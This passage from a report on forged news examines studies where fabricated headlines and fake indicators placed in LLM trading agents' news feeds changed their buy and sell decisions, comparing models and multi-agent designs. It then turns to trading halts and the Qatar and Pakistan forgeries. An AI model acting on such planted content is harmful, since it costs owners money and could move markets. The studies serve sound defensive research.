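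Wang and Saxena then varied the wording of a false report that had always worked. When they removed either the apparent source or the signs of urgency, its success rate fell from 100 percent to zero. They conclude that the agent responds to surface marks of credibility instead of evidence. But the fall to zero comes from one claim about one stock, with five runs for each wording. One of the details they treated as a source was a mention of a trading halt, which is arguably further evidence, since it would also give a human reader more reason to sell. They acknowledge that a study of AI forecasters found that the claimed publisher made no difference.

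The same forgery could succeed or fail depending on what the agent was about to do. A fake panel of technical indicators changed 91 percent of decisions when the agent would otherwise have done nothing, but only 12 percent when it was about to buy and the real indicators supported the purchase. False reports of a concrete event changed 69 percent of decisions in the first situation and 100 percent in the second.

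In a smaller test, agents that already owned the stock never changed their decision. They were about to sell anyway, and a forgery that pushed them to sell could not count as a success, so the result doesn't show that they were resistant. Forgeries succeeded 28 percent of the time when agents were told to trade cautiously, compared with 70 percent when they were told to trade aggressively, but the cautious instruction gave no protection on the two stocks that the agent had planned to buy.

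The 62 percent figure applies only once the agent has read the forgery, because Wang and Saxena placed every forgery directly in the agent's news. Sun Zheyuan's 17 articles about soda ash had few readers, although a program that collects every mention of a company may be easier to reach than a person. In a test on three stocks, adding up to 240 other headlines did not weaken the effect of a false report, but none of those headlines contradicted it. The agent also made one decision from daily data, so it could not wait a minute to see whether anyone else reported the same event, as a trader could in 2013.

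### Larger models and teams of agents

When Wang and Saxena tried five of their strongest forgeries on GPT-4o, the success rate fell from 65 percent on the smaller model to 44 percent. The fake indicators and a false claim that several sources agreed didn't work on GPT-4o, probably because real data in the same request contradicted them. But nothing in the request contradicted false events such as an invented arrest, and these still worked 93 percent of the time.

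GPT-5, which reasons at length before answering, changed its decision in 45 percent of cases. It was less vulnerable than GPT-4o to false events (43 percent) but more vulnerable to fake indicators (60 percent). GPT-5 was over a year old when the study appeared, so the strongest models of late 2026 might do better.

In most of the runs, the fabricated item carried a label marking it as adversarial. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, never acted on labelled items, but it changed 46 percent of its decisions when the same items appeared as ordinary headlines. Three models from OpenAI and Google changed 60 to 72 percent of theirs. A test that labels its forgeries can make a model look much safer than it is. These forgeries had already worked well on GPT-4o-mini, so an average forgery would probably succeed less often.

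Some trading systems use several agents in the hope that they will catch each other's mistakes. Wang and Saxena compared three such designs with a system that used a single agent, which the forgeries deceived 75 percent of the time in this test. In one design, a peer debate, three analyst agents exchanged views over two rounds before a trader agent acted, and the forgeries still succeeded 74 percent of the time. All three analysts had read the same forgery, and the trader agent mistook their repetition of it for independent agreement. People made the same mistake with the tariff-pause rumour of 2025, when several outlets repeated a single post.

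Hierarchical designs did much better. When a news analyst reported to a risk reviewer, who reported to the trader agent, the attack's success rate fell to 28 percent. It fell to 9 percent when three analysts worked separately and an aggregator compared their reports before passing on a summary. The false story still appeared in the intermediate reports, but the summary was hedged and the trader agent usually didn't act on the story.

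That 9 percent may partly reflect reluctance to act on any alarming news, including true news. Wang and Saxena confirmed that this design traded as often as the single agent on ordinary news, but only one stock in eight led to a trade, so the check tells us little about how the design would respond to a real arrest. Consulting more agents also takes time, and news quickly loses its value. Wang and Saxena discuss two other 2026 studies, one of which found that a well-chosen structure dampens the effect of false posts, while the other concluded that no structure is inherently robust.

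### Why a text filter is not enough

A filter that reads only the text of a news report cannot distinguish a true report from a forgery with identical wording. For example, a news agency might truthfully report a chief executive's arrest, and a forger could publish the same words when no arrest has taken place.

A forger who only copies the style of real news gets much of the same benefit. An agent might receive 1,000 alarming reports a year, of which 20 are good forgeries. A filter that blocks 90 percent of the forgeries because of features they share with real breaking news would also block about 90 percent of the true reports, or 882 out of 980. The owner would lose most of the news that made the agent useful. Removing the credibility cues that worked on Wang and Saxena's agent would have the same drawback, since real reports also name sources and sound urgent.

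A filter can catch clumsy forgeries, but catching good ones requires information from outside the text, such as proof of who sent it or confirmation from an independent source. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* found no academic system that both verified where a news item came from and checked it against other outlets.

Wang and Saxena also suggest limiting the size of a trade according to the strength of the evidence, so that an agent could act on a single unconfirmed report before checking it, but with only a small part of the account. If the report were true, the owner would make less money than with a full trade, but a forgery would do far less damage. They have not tested the idea.

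### Attackers with more access

Three other studies gave the attacker more power than a public account provides. *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) altered real headlines in ways that a program would read but a person would not see. *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) rewrote news repeatedly, using the agent's reactions to improve the next version. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tampered with the information inside the operator's system.

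| Study | What the attacker could do | Test | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fake News, Real Crashes* | Post in public, without knowing the agent | 15 stocks, one decision at a time | 62% of decisions changed |
| Rizvani and colleagues | Alter one stock's headlines on one day | 10 stocks over 14 months | Return 3.2 to 3.7 percentage points lower on average, 17.7 at worst |
| Liu and colleagues | Add fake news daily, observe the agent's reactions and alter part of its instructions | Bitcoin over 60 days | 27% of decisions changed |
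| Yan and colleagues | Replace news inside the operator's system | About 100 stocks over one month | Return of 5.26%, against 11.59% with genuine news |

The results can't be ranked because they measure different things. Rizvani and colleagues tested a trading system that combined a price forecast with a language model's scores for headlines. Without an attack, it earned 19.2 percent over the 14 months. Their abstract calls the losses annual, but the experiments measured the whole period. One day's altered headlines could lower the return by several points because a wrong trade changed how much money was available for every later trade. For the same reason, some attacks raised the return, by up to 4.6 points. The worst loss, 17.7 points, therefore reflects the simulated account's sensitivity to small changes as much as the harm a headline can do. This kind of attack is also easier to filter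 out, since a program can compare the text it receives with what a person would see.

In the Bitcoin study, the attack changed 16 of the agent's 60 decisions, or 27 percent. The paper also reports that 69 percent of the news the agent retrieved was fake, which Ren and colleagues misread as the share of fake items that reached the agent. The agent's return fell only slightly, from 23.5 to 22.3 percent, while rival attack methods that changed fewer decisions raised it, in one case to 52.7 percent. When the agent also received a summary of recent price history, the attack changed only 11 decisions.

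An agent that trades on fabricated news can end up better off, because a forger who controls the direction of its trades doesn't control what the market does afterwards. Wang and Saxena simulated two months of repeated forgeries against accounts that started with $10,000 each. False good news left the accounts $1,309 better off on average than they would otherwise have been, mostly because of one stock, and false bad news left them $309 worse off.

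Yan and colleagues' results suggest that false news can be worse than none. An agent that chose its own tools and steps earned 5.26 percent with fake news and 7.81 percent with no news. A second agent, which followed a fixed procedure, earned 5.83 percent with fake news. Yan and colleagues regard the second agent as more robust, but they didn't report its return with genuine news, so the comparison is incomplete. False account records did far more damage to this agent than fake news did. It kept selling a stock because its records wrongly showed it still owned some, and it lost 61 percent.

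### Whether many agents would trade together

All four studies replayed historical prices, so the simulated trades could not affect the market. Whether a forgery that deceives one agent could cause a crash depends on how many agents act on it at about the same time and how much money they control.

Wang and Saxena fear that agents will remove the disagreement that keeps markets liquid. When some people sell on bad news, others doubt it and buy. Agents that read the same feeds with the same few models might all sell within seconds, triggering stop-loss orders and further selling by programs that follow price trends. Their tests give this some support, since the same forgeries worked on models from three companies. Lopez-Lira and Tang found that the profits from trading on a language model's reading of headlines fall as more investors use such models. We would expect profits to fall if many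 of these investors were making the same trades, but the decline also means that prices reflect true news faster.

But their tests also showed large differences between agents. Average success ranged from 34 percent on Microsoft to 87 percent on Amazon, and it varied with the agent's instructions and holdings. A false report of an arrest might make one agent sell, another cancel a purchase and a third do nothing. *TrustTrade* (2026), which tested ways to make agents' decisions more stable, also reports "substantial heterogeneity" between agents. Real customers follow different stocks and write different instructions, and those who approve each trade will do so at different times. Even so, a price would move if many more agents sold than bought.

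The effect on prices also depends on how much money the agents control. In the simulation, each false piece of good news led the agent to invest about $16,000 of the $20,000 available to it, half of which was borrowed. If all 150,000 Robinhood accounts did the same, they would buy $2.4 billion of shares, an unrealistic upper limit. If 1 percent of them invested $1,000 each, the total would be $1.5 million. By comparison, traders exchanged futures covering about $49 billion of shares in three minutes after the AP tweet. Retail agents in late 2026 probably could not have moved the whole market much by themselves, but $1.5 million of orders within seconds could move the price of a small company's shares. Nobody knows how much money private firms' agents control, because a firm with a profitable agent has good reason to keep it secret.

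The effect would also depend on market makers. The Information, a technology news outlet, suggested that agents' orders might be less profitable for market makers if agents react to news faster than people do, but more profitable if their strategies are easy to predict. Market makers might withdraw, as some traders did in 2013, if they fear that agents have information they lack. If they see that many agents are reacting to a doubtful headline, they might instead take the other side of the trades, which would limit the price move at the expense of the agents' owners.

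Financial supervisors have so far focused mainly on individual firms' responsibilities. According to Ren and colleagues, American bank regulators issued new guidance in April 2026 on managing the risks of financial models, but excluded generative AI and AI agents because they were new and changing rapidly. The European Union's markets regulator, ESMA, holds investment firms fully responsible for trading algorithms they get from others. In June, members of Congress pressed the SEC on how it would oversee trading agents. Supervisors who check each firm carefully could still miss a danger that arises only when thousands of customers' agents react to the same post. Ren and colleagues list examining many agents at once as an unsolved problem.

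## Trading halts, price limits and cancelled trades

A trading program can sell within seconds of reading a forgery, while the first denial usually takes minutes. American exchanges have several rules that pause trading when prices move sharply, and their officials can sometimes cancel trades afterwards. The exchanges designed most of these rules for crashes and mistyped orders, and only the news halt depends on what investors are reading.

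| Brake | Trigger | Length of pause | Who decides | How trading restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide circuit breaker | S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close | At least 15 minutes at 7% and 13%; rest of the day at 20% | Automatic | Auction in each share |
| Price band on one share | Price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds | 5 minutes, sometimes longer | Listing exchange, following a fixed rule | Auction on the listing exchange |
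| News halt | Important news is pending or needs explaining | Not fixed | Listing exchange's staff | Auction on the listing exchange |
| Overnight pause in stock-index futures | 3.5% move within an hour | 2 minutes | Automatic | Orders collect during the pause, then trade |
| Pause in crude oil, metal and cryptocurrency futures | 10% move within an hour | 2 minutes | Automatic | Orders collect during the pause, then trade |

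### The whole market

The 7 and 13 percent levels apply only between 9.30 a.m. and 3.25 p.m., according to NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024). Each can stop trading only once a day, so after a 7 percent halt, the next one comes only if the index falls 13 percent below the previous close. Investors can cancel their orders during a halt. In the auction that follows, the exchange sets one price for all the orders that can trade with each other. If buy and sell orders are badly out of balance, the firm responsible for a share on the New York Stock Exchange may run its auction by hand, which can take longer than 15 minutes.

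These thresholds had been in force for two weeks when intruders hijacked the AP's Twitter account in April 2013. The S&P 500 had closed at 1,562.50 the day before, so the first trigger was a 7 percent fall, to 1,453. The index dropped only to 1,563.03 after the false tweet. Because share prices had risen that morning, this was still half a point above the previous close, the level from which the circuit breaker measured declines.

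The index was at 1,578 before the tweet and would have had to drop 125 points, or 7.9 percent, to reach the trigger. It dropped 15 points. In the belief model, a report can cause a 7.9 percent fall only if the real event would lower the index by at least that much. If a real attack would have lowered it by 10 percent, traders would have needed to think the tweet 79 percent likely to be true, instead of the about 9 percent implied by the 15-point drop.

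Also, only a fall in prices triggers the circuit breaker, so the rise that followed the false report of a tariff pause in April 2025 could not have set it off, however large it was.

### Single shares

The exchanges designed price bands for single shares after the crash of 6 May 2010, and the SEC approved them in 2012. FINRA's *Limit Up/Limit Down (LULD) Plan* explains that the bands prevent trades outside a set range, while trading pauses "accommodate more fundamental price moves".

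The middle of the band is the average price of the last five minutes' trades, according to an NYSE fact sheet. According to Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ*, the band for shares above $3 extends 5 percent each way for large companies and 10 percent for most others, and it is wider for cheaper shares. In the LULD Plan website's example, a $25 share with a 5 percent band can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. If the lowest price any seller will accept drops to $23.75, a 15-second countdown begins. Trading continues if buyers take all the shares offered at that price, or sellers withdraw them, within the 15 seconds. Otherwise the listing exchange declares a five-minute pause, which it may extend by another five minutes.

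Emulex shares had no such protection in August 2000. They fell from $103.94, when Bloomberg repeated the forged press release at 10.13 a.m., to $43 before Nasdaq halted trading at 10.29. A 10 percent band would have paused trading at about $93.55. If the shares had reached that price by 10.14 and reopened there five minutes later, the next limits would have been $84.19 and then $75.77. The third pause would have begun around 10.24 and lasted until about the time of the halt, so the shares would have lost 27 percent in those 16 minutes instead of 59 percent.

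This calculation is optimistic because a reopening auction can set a price below the old band if enough people want to sell. The bands also slow a false rise but don't prevent it. Avon's shares rose by about a fifth after the false bid in 2015 despite three halts, which is about what a 5 percent band would produce.

### Halts for news

A company that is about to publish important news during trading hours must warn its exchange, which can halt trading until investors have had time to read the news. If a share's price is moving for no known reason, exchange staff can also halt trading for as long as they think necessary and ask the company to explain. On Nasdaq, trading restarts with an auction called the Halt Cross, described in a 2026 filing to the SEC. The SEC can also suspend trading in a share for up to ten business days.

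A news halt is the trading curb best suited to a forgery, because exchange staff can wait for the truth before trading resumes. But somebody must first notice the problem. Nasdaq halted trading in Emulex only after the company had disowned the release. When it halted United Airlines in 2008, the shares had already recovered more than half of their fall. The 83-minute halt came too late to help people who had sold at the bottom, but those who still held shares knew the story was false when trading resumed.

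### Futures

CME Group runs the largest American futures exchanges. It bases its hourly price limits on a fixed percentage of the previous day's settlement price, the official price at which the exchange values everyone's positions at the end of each day. It subtracts that amount from the highest price of the past 60 minutes to set the lower limit, and adds it to the lowest price to set the upper limit. Trading pauses if the price goes beyond either limit, and the 60-minute count then restarts. The percentage is 10% for crude oil and cryptocurrencies, according to CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers*. *SER 8991* (2022), a CME Group notice to members, gives the aim as "continuous price discovery with less market disruption".

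Stock index futures have different rules by day and by night. Overnight, they cannot trade more than 7 percent from the afternoon's reference price, and they pause after a 3.5 percent move within an hour. To trigger that pause, an overnight tweet like the AP's would have had to move the futures almost four times as far as the 2013 tweet moved the index. During the day, the futures halt when the stock market does. When they reach the 7 percent limit, a two-minute monitoring period begins, during which trading can continue at or above the limit, according to CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

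### Did crude oil pause in March 2026?

On 10 March 2026 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, mistakenly posted that the Navy had escorted a tanker through the Strait of Hormuz. Financial News (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that West Texas Intermediate, the American benchmark crude, fell 19 percent to $76.73 a barrel. That percentage is correct only if measured from the previous day's settlement price, so some of the fall may have come before the post.

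InvestmentNews' *Oil rollercoaster as a proclamation and a deleted message fuel volatility* (2026) reports that WTI settled on Tuesday at $83.45, down $11.32, so Monday's settlement price was $94.77. Ten percent of that, rounded down to the cent as CME's rule requires, is $9.47. The fall to $76.73 should therefore have caused a pause only if WTI had traded above $86.20 in the preceding hour.

A CME market note from that day, *WTI crude oil futures fell sharply amid global supply concerns* (2026), put WTI in the "mid $86 range" but gave no time. If the hour's highest price was $86.50, the drop was $9.77 and trading should have paused, but a high of $86.00 would make the drop $9.27, too small to trigger a pause.

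The public record doesn't show whether the Hormuz escort claim led to a pause in crude trading. Argus Media's *Hormuz escort claim pushes oil futures lower* (2026) reports WTI at about $81 at 1.40 p.m. and mentions no pause. The only crude pause CME is known to have announced that month was on Sunday 1 March, just after the war in the Middle East began. It lasted from 5.00 to 5.02 p.m. Central time, at the start of the week's trading, according to Deep News' *Crude Oil Futures Trigger Circuit Breaker at NYMEX Opening*.

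But CME announces each pause in a status message in its market data, so the lack of a press statement about 10 March is weak evidence that no pause occurred. Anyone with that day's data could check. The trigger may also have been different, since CME can change it at short notice. In March 2020 it raised crude's trigger from 7 to 15 percent with immediate effect (CME Group, *SER 8566*, 2020).

The same doubt applies to 23 March, when President Trump announced a genuine delay to attacks on Iran. WTI fell from close to $99 to $86, according to a Reuters report in BNN Bloomberg's *Traders bet 500 million on oil price just before Trump's post* (2026). A pause required a fall of roughly $9.90 within an hour, so this fall was large enough if it happened that quickly. Crude futures on India's Multi Commodity Exchange did hit their lower price limit that day, after falling 9 percent, according to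 ETV Bharat's *Crude Oil Futures Hits Lower Circuit* (2026).

### Bitcoin and Litecoin

Bitcoin trades at all hours on many exchanges around the world, and no common rule halts trading on all of them at once. CME has a 10 percent rule for cryptocurrency futures. When somebody hijacked the SEC's account in January 2024, a halt under that rule would have required a move of about $4,700 within an hour. The largest move was a little over $2,000, so the rule would not have halted trading even if every bitcoin exchange had adopted it.

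Litecoin moved much further on the false Walmart release, from $175 to $233.44 in about 15 minutes. If CME's rule had applied, with a previous settlement price of $175, trading would have paused at about $192.50, $210 and $227.50, for six minutes in total. Walmart took most of an hour to deny the release, so the pauses would have ended long before the denial. They might still have helped if traders had used the time to look for the announcement on Walmart's press site.

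Most denials take longer to arrive than a trading pause lasts. The AP disowned its tweet within a few minutes, but the SEC took 15 minutes and Avon about 30. A two-minute pause would have ended before any of the company denials. A five-minute pause would probably have helped only in the AP's case, where the price moved much too little to trigger one.

### Whether halts calm a market

A halt gives doubtful traders time to check an announcement and frightened market makers time to return, which should bring the price closer to what people would pay after checking. In *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019), Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath found that pauses in single shares on Nasdaq helped the market find a better-informed price, but that prices swung more and liquidity was worse once trading resumed.

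A halt can also cause some of the selling it is supposed to stop. Suppose the index is down 6 percent and an investor needs to sell some shares by the evening. She might wait for a better price if there were no circuit breaker, but with one in place she may sell at once for fear of being unable to sell later. If many others do the same, they push the fall to 7 percent and trigger the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the argument in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994).

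*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov and colleagues, presents a later model that adds borrowing. In this model, optimists who have borrowed to buy shares cannot cut their positions during a halt, so they sell as one approaches. Pessimists then set the price, which is more likely to fall far enough to trigger a halt than it would be without the rule.

In the most famous example, China's exchanges introduced a circuit breaker on 4 January 2016. It stopped trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 index of large companies fell 5 percent, and for the rest of the day at 7 percent. The index reached both levels that afternoon, the second within ten minutes of trading resuming. On 7 January it fell 5 percent in the first 15 minutes and 7 percent almost as soon as trading restarted, so the market was open for less than half an hour that day. The regulator suspended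 the rule that night, after four trading days, and said its harm had outweighed its benefits.

The speed of the second fall on both days is hard to explain without the magnet effect. After the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points was enough to close the market for the day, whereas the first two American levels are six points apart. But investors also had other reasons to sell, since the yuan was falling and a ban on share sales by large investors was about to expire. Four days of trading are too few to tell how much of the fall the rule caused. Evidence from Taiwan, which limited each share to a 7 percent move a day, is also mixed. David Cho, Jeffrey Russell and colleagues (2003) found in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* that prices rose faster as they approached the upper limit, but found only weak evidence that they fell faster near the lower one.

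The American market-wide circuit breaker had its first real test under the present thresholds at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when it halted trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020 (Moomoo's *What is Circuit Breakers?*). On 9 March, Stacey Cunningham, the president of the New York Stock Exchange, said it was "operating as it's supposed to" (ThinkAdvisor's *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* (2020)).

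A year later, a working group of exchanges and trading firms also concluded that the halts had worked as intended and seemed to have calmed the market without doing harm. The SEC made the rules permanent in March 2022, in an order titled *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022).

The exchanges were judging their own rule, and no one can know how the market would have behaved on those days without it. Three of the four halts came within minutes of the opening, which left investors hardly any time to rush to sell as the threshold approached. On three of the four days, the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped. This doesn't count against the halts, because the bad news was true and prices should have fallen. For the same reason, March 2020 is a poor guide to forgeries, where a delay should help the price recover. No study seems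 to have measured how halts work when the news is false.

Halts have sometimes added to the confusion. On 24 August 2015 the price bands triggered nearly 1,300 pauses, many of them in funds whose prices then diverged from the value of the shares they held. A subcommittee advising the SEC later proposed changes that would have eliminated many halts, according to Markets Media's *EMSAC Looks to Reduce Trading Halts* (2016).

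On 27 January 2026 natural gas futures paused at the close for two minutes instead of the intended five seconds. The pause was the ninth in a day, and it distorted the settlement price (Bloomberg's *The Two Minutes That Made Traders Lose Faith in the Gas Market*).

Thailand's stock exchange (SET) requires its members to suspend algorithmic trading during a market-wide halt, which gives people time to check the information their programs have been using. However, the exchange said in its *Consultative Paper Rules on Circuit Breaker* (2026) that the rule might no longer suit current conditions and could affect the whole market, and it asked for comments on changing it.

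### Cancelling trades

An exchange can cancel a "clearly erroneous" trade, one with an obvious mistake in the price, size or name of the share, such as when someone types $5 instead of $50. Under the Nasdaq rule, the firm that made the trade must send a written request with the time, the price and its reasons for thinking the trade was an error. An official then decides whether to cancel it.

The official compares the trade's price with a reference price, usually that of the last trade before it. For a share above $50, the guideline is a difference of at least 3 percent in regular hours and 6 percent outside them. A filing to the SEC explains that exchanges have allowed fewer reviews during the day since 2022 because price bands already prevent most wild trades.

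Almost no trade made on a forgery would qualify for cancellation. The whole fall after the AP tweet was under 1 percent. Emulex lost more than half its value, but over thousands of trades, most of them at prices close to the one before. Someone who sold at $43 sold at the market price, and the only mistake was that traders believed the forgery.

It seems unfair to let those trades stand, especially when a stop-loss order sold the shares of an investor who never saw the message, because the buyer gains from a lie at the seller's expense. In the AP case, cancelling the trades would also have prevented anyone from losing money because of a compromised password.

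But a promise to cancel trades would make people more willing to act on forgeries. A trader who sells before checking a report now risks having sold too cheaply if it is false. If the exchange returned the shares whenever a report proved false, that risk would disappear, and selling would be profitable at any probability above zero that the report was true. The fund in the earlier example needed that probability to be 18 percent before selling into a 0.9 percent fall, but with guaranteed cancellation it would sell even if the probability were close to zero.

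Cancelling trades made on false news would discourage buyers. Rick Fier bought shares during the AP crash because he doubted the news. Under a cancellation rule, he would have lost money if the news was true and made nothing if it was false, so he would have had no reason to buy. Prices would then fall further before buyers stepped in.

Many buyers also resell within minutes or protect themselves with a second trade on another exchange, so cancelling one trade can leave them with a loss on the other. After the crash of May 2010, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent above or below those just before the worst of the fall. Officials who investigated the crash reported that some firms had become less willing to trade because they didn't know which trades would be cancelled.

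Exchange officials can compare two prices in minutes, but to cancel trades because a report was false, they would also have to decide quickly whether it was true. The hijacked SEC account announced an approval that the agency gave the next day, and the tariff pause that the White House called "fake news" came two days later. Officials asked to cancel those trades would have had to decide whether each report was false or only early.

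Taking the money from the forger avoids these problems because it doesn't affect honest buyers. But it rarely compensates victims fully. Few forgers could repay what investors lost, and Mark Jakob almost certainly couldn't.

### Trading through the night

In April 2026 the SEC approved Nasdaq's (2025) plan to trade shares 23 hours a day, five days a week. The price bands for single shares and the market-wide circuit breaker operate only during regular hours. For its night session Nasdaq will rely on its rule for cancelling erroneous trades, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2026), but that rule does not protect against a forgery.

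The overnight break in trading has so far given companies time to respond to forgeries, as it did for the Rocky Mountain Chocolate Factory in 2012. With a night session, traders could buy shares in response to a false takeover bid while the people able to deny it were asleep.

Regulators have been more cautious about oil. On 8 July 2026 CME tried to list a crude contract that would trade 24/7. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which was still collecting public comments on the idea, blocked it (Markets Media's *CFTC Blocks CME’s 24/7 Trading for Crude Oil Futures* (2026)). Two weeks later the CFTC gave the public another 30 days to comment (Argus Media's *CFTC extends review of 24/7 oil futures trading* (2026)).

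Energy Connects' *CFTC Considers Blocking CME’s 24/7 Oil Contract Bid* reported that a senior official at the agency had worried that round-the-clock oil trading could worsen price swings during geopolitical crises. The concern applies to forgeries too. If a false report of an attack appeared on a Saturday night now, governments would have almost a day to deny it before the main crude futures reopened on Sunday evening. With weekend trading, the first sellers could act at once, probably with few buyers at their screens.

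## Forged statements in disputes between states

Most traders want to know when a statement that moved the market was forged, because they may have sold by mistake, but a government in a dispute may prefer to ignore the denial. In May 2017, Qatar disowned a fabricated speech attributed to its ruler within an hour, yet four Arab states still broke off relations with it twelve days later.

### The speech the emir never gave

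Qatar is a small, gas-rich monarchy whose only land border is with Saudi Arabia. On Tuesday 23 May 2017 its emir, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad Al Thani, attended a military graduation ceremony. At 12.14 that night, according to the foreign ministry, as reported in Dawn, hackers broke into the website of the state-run Qatar News Agency (QNA). They posted a report of a speech he had supposedly given at the ceremony.

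The forged report quoted the emir as calling Iran "a regional and Islamic power that cannot be ignored", praising the Palestinian movement Hamas, hinting that his neighbours threatened him, and speaking of tensions with President Trump's administration. QNA's hijacked Twitter account then announced that Qatar was withdrawing its ambassadors from several nearby countries. Trump had just left Saudi Arabia, where he had met the Gulf's rulers, including the emir, and declared them united.

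Qatar says it alerted broadcasters across the region within 45 minutes, but the hackers still had access. Later that morning the false remarks appeared in a ticker under a video of the ceremony on QNA's YouTube channel, according to The Independent's *UAE hacked Qatari government sites, sparking regional upheaval*, a reprint of a Washington Post report. Anyone who checked the website against the agency's other channels would have found the same remarks there.

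The emir almost certainly gave no speech. Cameras filmed the ceremony, but nobody has produced a recording of him speaking. Al-bab's *Report of Qatar emir's 'inflammatory speech' was faked* (2017) quotes Jassim Mater Kunji, who took part as a cadet, as saying that the emir "didn't make any speech at all". Kunji worked for Al Jazeera, the Qatari-funded broadcaster, so he was hardly neutral, but a speech in front of cadets would have had many other witnesses.

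Saudi and Emirati media continued to treat the remarks as real. The Saudi-owned broadcaster Al Arabiya ran an article headlined "Proof that Qatar News Agency was not hacked". Gulf News, a Dubai newspaper, argued that the statement had appeared on QNA's website, its Twitter account and Qatari state television, but al-bab pointed out that these all derived from the one false report. The New Arab's *Sky News Arabia leads 'fake news' campaign targeting Qatar* reported that the official Saudi and Emirati news agencies had not taken down their stories hours after the denial. The New Arab is Qatari-owned, but Dawn also reported that broadcasters in both countries continued to run the story.

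Qatar's neighbours had some reason to discount the denial, since a government whose ruler really had said such things might also blame hackers. If an official gave the speech a 50 percent chance of being genuine, and expected Qatar to deny a fake speech for certain and a genuine one 80 percent of the time, the denial would lower that chance only to 44 percent.

The lack of a recording is much better evidence that the speech was fake. If a real speech had a 90 percent chance of producing some sound or video within days, the lack of any lowers the probability that it was real from 44 to about 7 percent. Even if Qatar had a 50 percent chance of suppressing every recording, the probability falls to 29 percent. An official who wanted to know the truth could have concluded by the end of the week that the speech was probably fake.

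Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt banned Qatari media, citing remarks attributed to Qatar's emir. On 5 June 2017 they cut diplomatic and trade ties. The Saudi-led group also ordered Qatari nationals to leave and closed its land, air and sea routes to the country. Later that month it issued 13 demands, including the closure of Al Jazeera, and Qatar rejected them. The two sides did not agree to restore relations until January 2021. Nobody used force, although The Intercept reported in 2018 that Saudi Arabia had planned to invade in the summer of 2017.

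### Who planted it

Snopes recounts that CNN reported on 6 June that American investigators blamed Russian hackers. In July, American intelligence officials told the Washington Post that senior members of the UAE's government had discussed the plan on 23 May, the day before the false report appeared. The American officials did not know whether the UAE had carried out the hack itself or paid someone else to do it. Both accounts could be true if Emirati officials hired Russians, but no public evidence shows that they did.

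The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef al-Otaiba, said his country had "no role whatsoever". Anwar Gargash, a UAE minister, told an audience in London that the story was "not true", according to DW's *UAE denies Qatar media hack* (2017).

Qatar published some technical evidence of its own. *Statement by GCO Director in response to NBC News*, from Qatar's Government Communications Office, describes a spike in visits to QNA's website from the UAE in the hour before the hack, as if people there were waiting for something to appear. Qatar's attorney general said that the hackers had used iPhones from the boycotting countries. Web logs can show roughly where visitors connected from but not who sent them, and Qatar was a party to the dispute. The American officials spoke anonymously about intelligence that outsiders have not seen. The case against the UAE is stronger than that against any other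 government, but it remains unproven.

### Cause or pretext

The sequence of events is the best argument that the forgery caused the crisis. The dispute had been fairly quiet since Qatar signed an agreement with its neighbours in 2014, and the Gulf's rulers had met in Riyadh only days before the remarks appeared. The bans followed at once, and the governments that imposed them cited the remarks as their reason. Gulf News said it was "stunned" by what the emir had said. Many officials and journalists who knew nothing of any plan probably believed the remarks were real.

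There is more evidence that the forged statement served as a pretext. Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Bahrain had already accused Qatar in 2013 of sheltering their dissidents, supporting the Muslim Brotherhood, funding terrorists and using its media to destabilise them. The 13 demands of 2017 addressed many of the same complaints. Qatar's Government Communications Office claims that the false quotes provided the material for the demands, but Qatar's neighbours had wanted Al Jazeera silenced long before the hack.

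The quarrel was also getting worse before 24 May. The Huffington Post reported that leaked emails showed Otaiba conducting a yearlong campaign to discredit Qatar in Washington. Two think tanks held a conference critical of Qatar there on 23 May, and Qatar counted 13 hostile opinion articles in American publications in the six weeks before it. The Financial Times traced the break to a ransom of up to $1 billion that Qatar had supposedly paid to militant groups in April. Qatar says it paid the Iraqi government, not militants.

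The four governments also had twelve days to investigate before they broke off relations, and by July they no longer needed the quotes to justify the break. When Otaiba denied the hack, he immediately changed the subject to Qatar's alleged funding of extremists and did not argue that the emir's supposed words were genuine. If the American officials were right, the UAE's leaders had commissioned the deception and so cannot have been fooled by it. The American officials did not know whether Saudi Arabia, Bahrain or Egypt had taken part.

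The forgery probably determined when the break came and gave the four governments something to show their own publics. Without it, the same grievances would probably have led to a break over something else, as they had in 2014, when three of the four withdrew their ambassadors from Qatar with no forgery involved.

### A nuclear threat that nobody made

In December 2016 a website called AWDNews published a story claiming that Israel's defence minister had threatened to destroy Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it sent ground troops into Syria. The story attributed the threat to Moshe Yaalon, who had left the job that May, so checking the minister's name would have given readers good reason to doubt the rest of the story.

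Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, took the forged statement seriously. On 23 December he tweeted that "Israel forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too". Meyer's *Fake News, Real Consequences* gives the full text. TRT World's *Pakistani defence minister falls victim to fake news* describes the tweet as a threat to retaliate in kind. That is stronger than what Asif wrote, but the threat was implicit coming from a minister in a country with about 120 nuclear warheads.

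Israel and Pakistan had no diplomatic relations, so Israel's defence ministry answered Asif on Twitter the next day, saying that Yaalon had never made the statement. Asif deleted his tweet. There is no sign that either country changed the readiness of its forces.

In Meyer's judgement, a similar mistake during a nuclear standoff could be disastrous. The circumstances in 2016 were unusually forgiving because the two countries are thousands of kilometres apart and had no troops facing each other, and Asif lost only some dignity by backing down.

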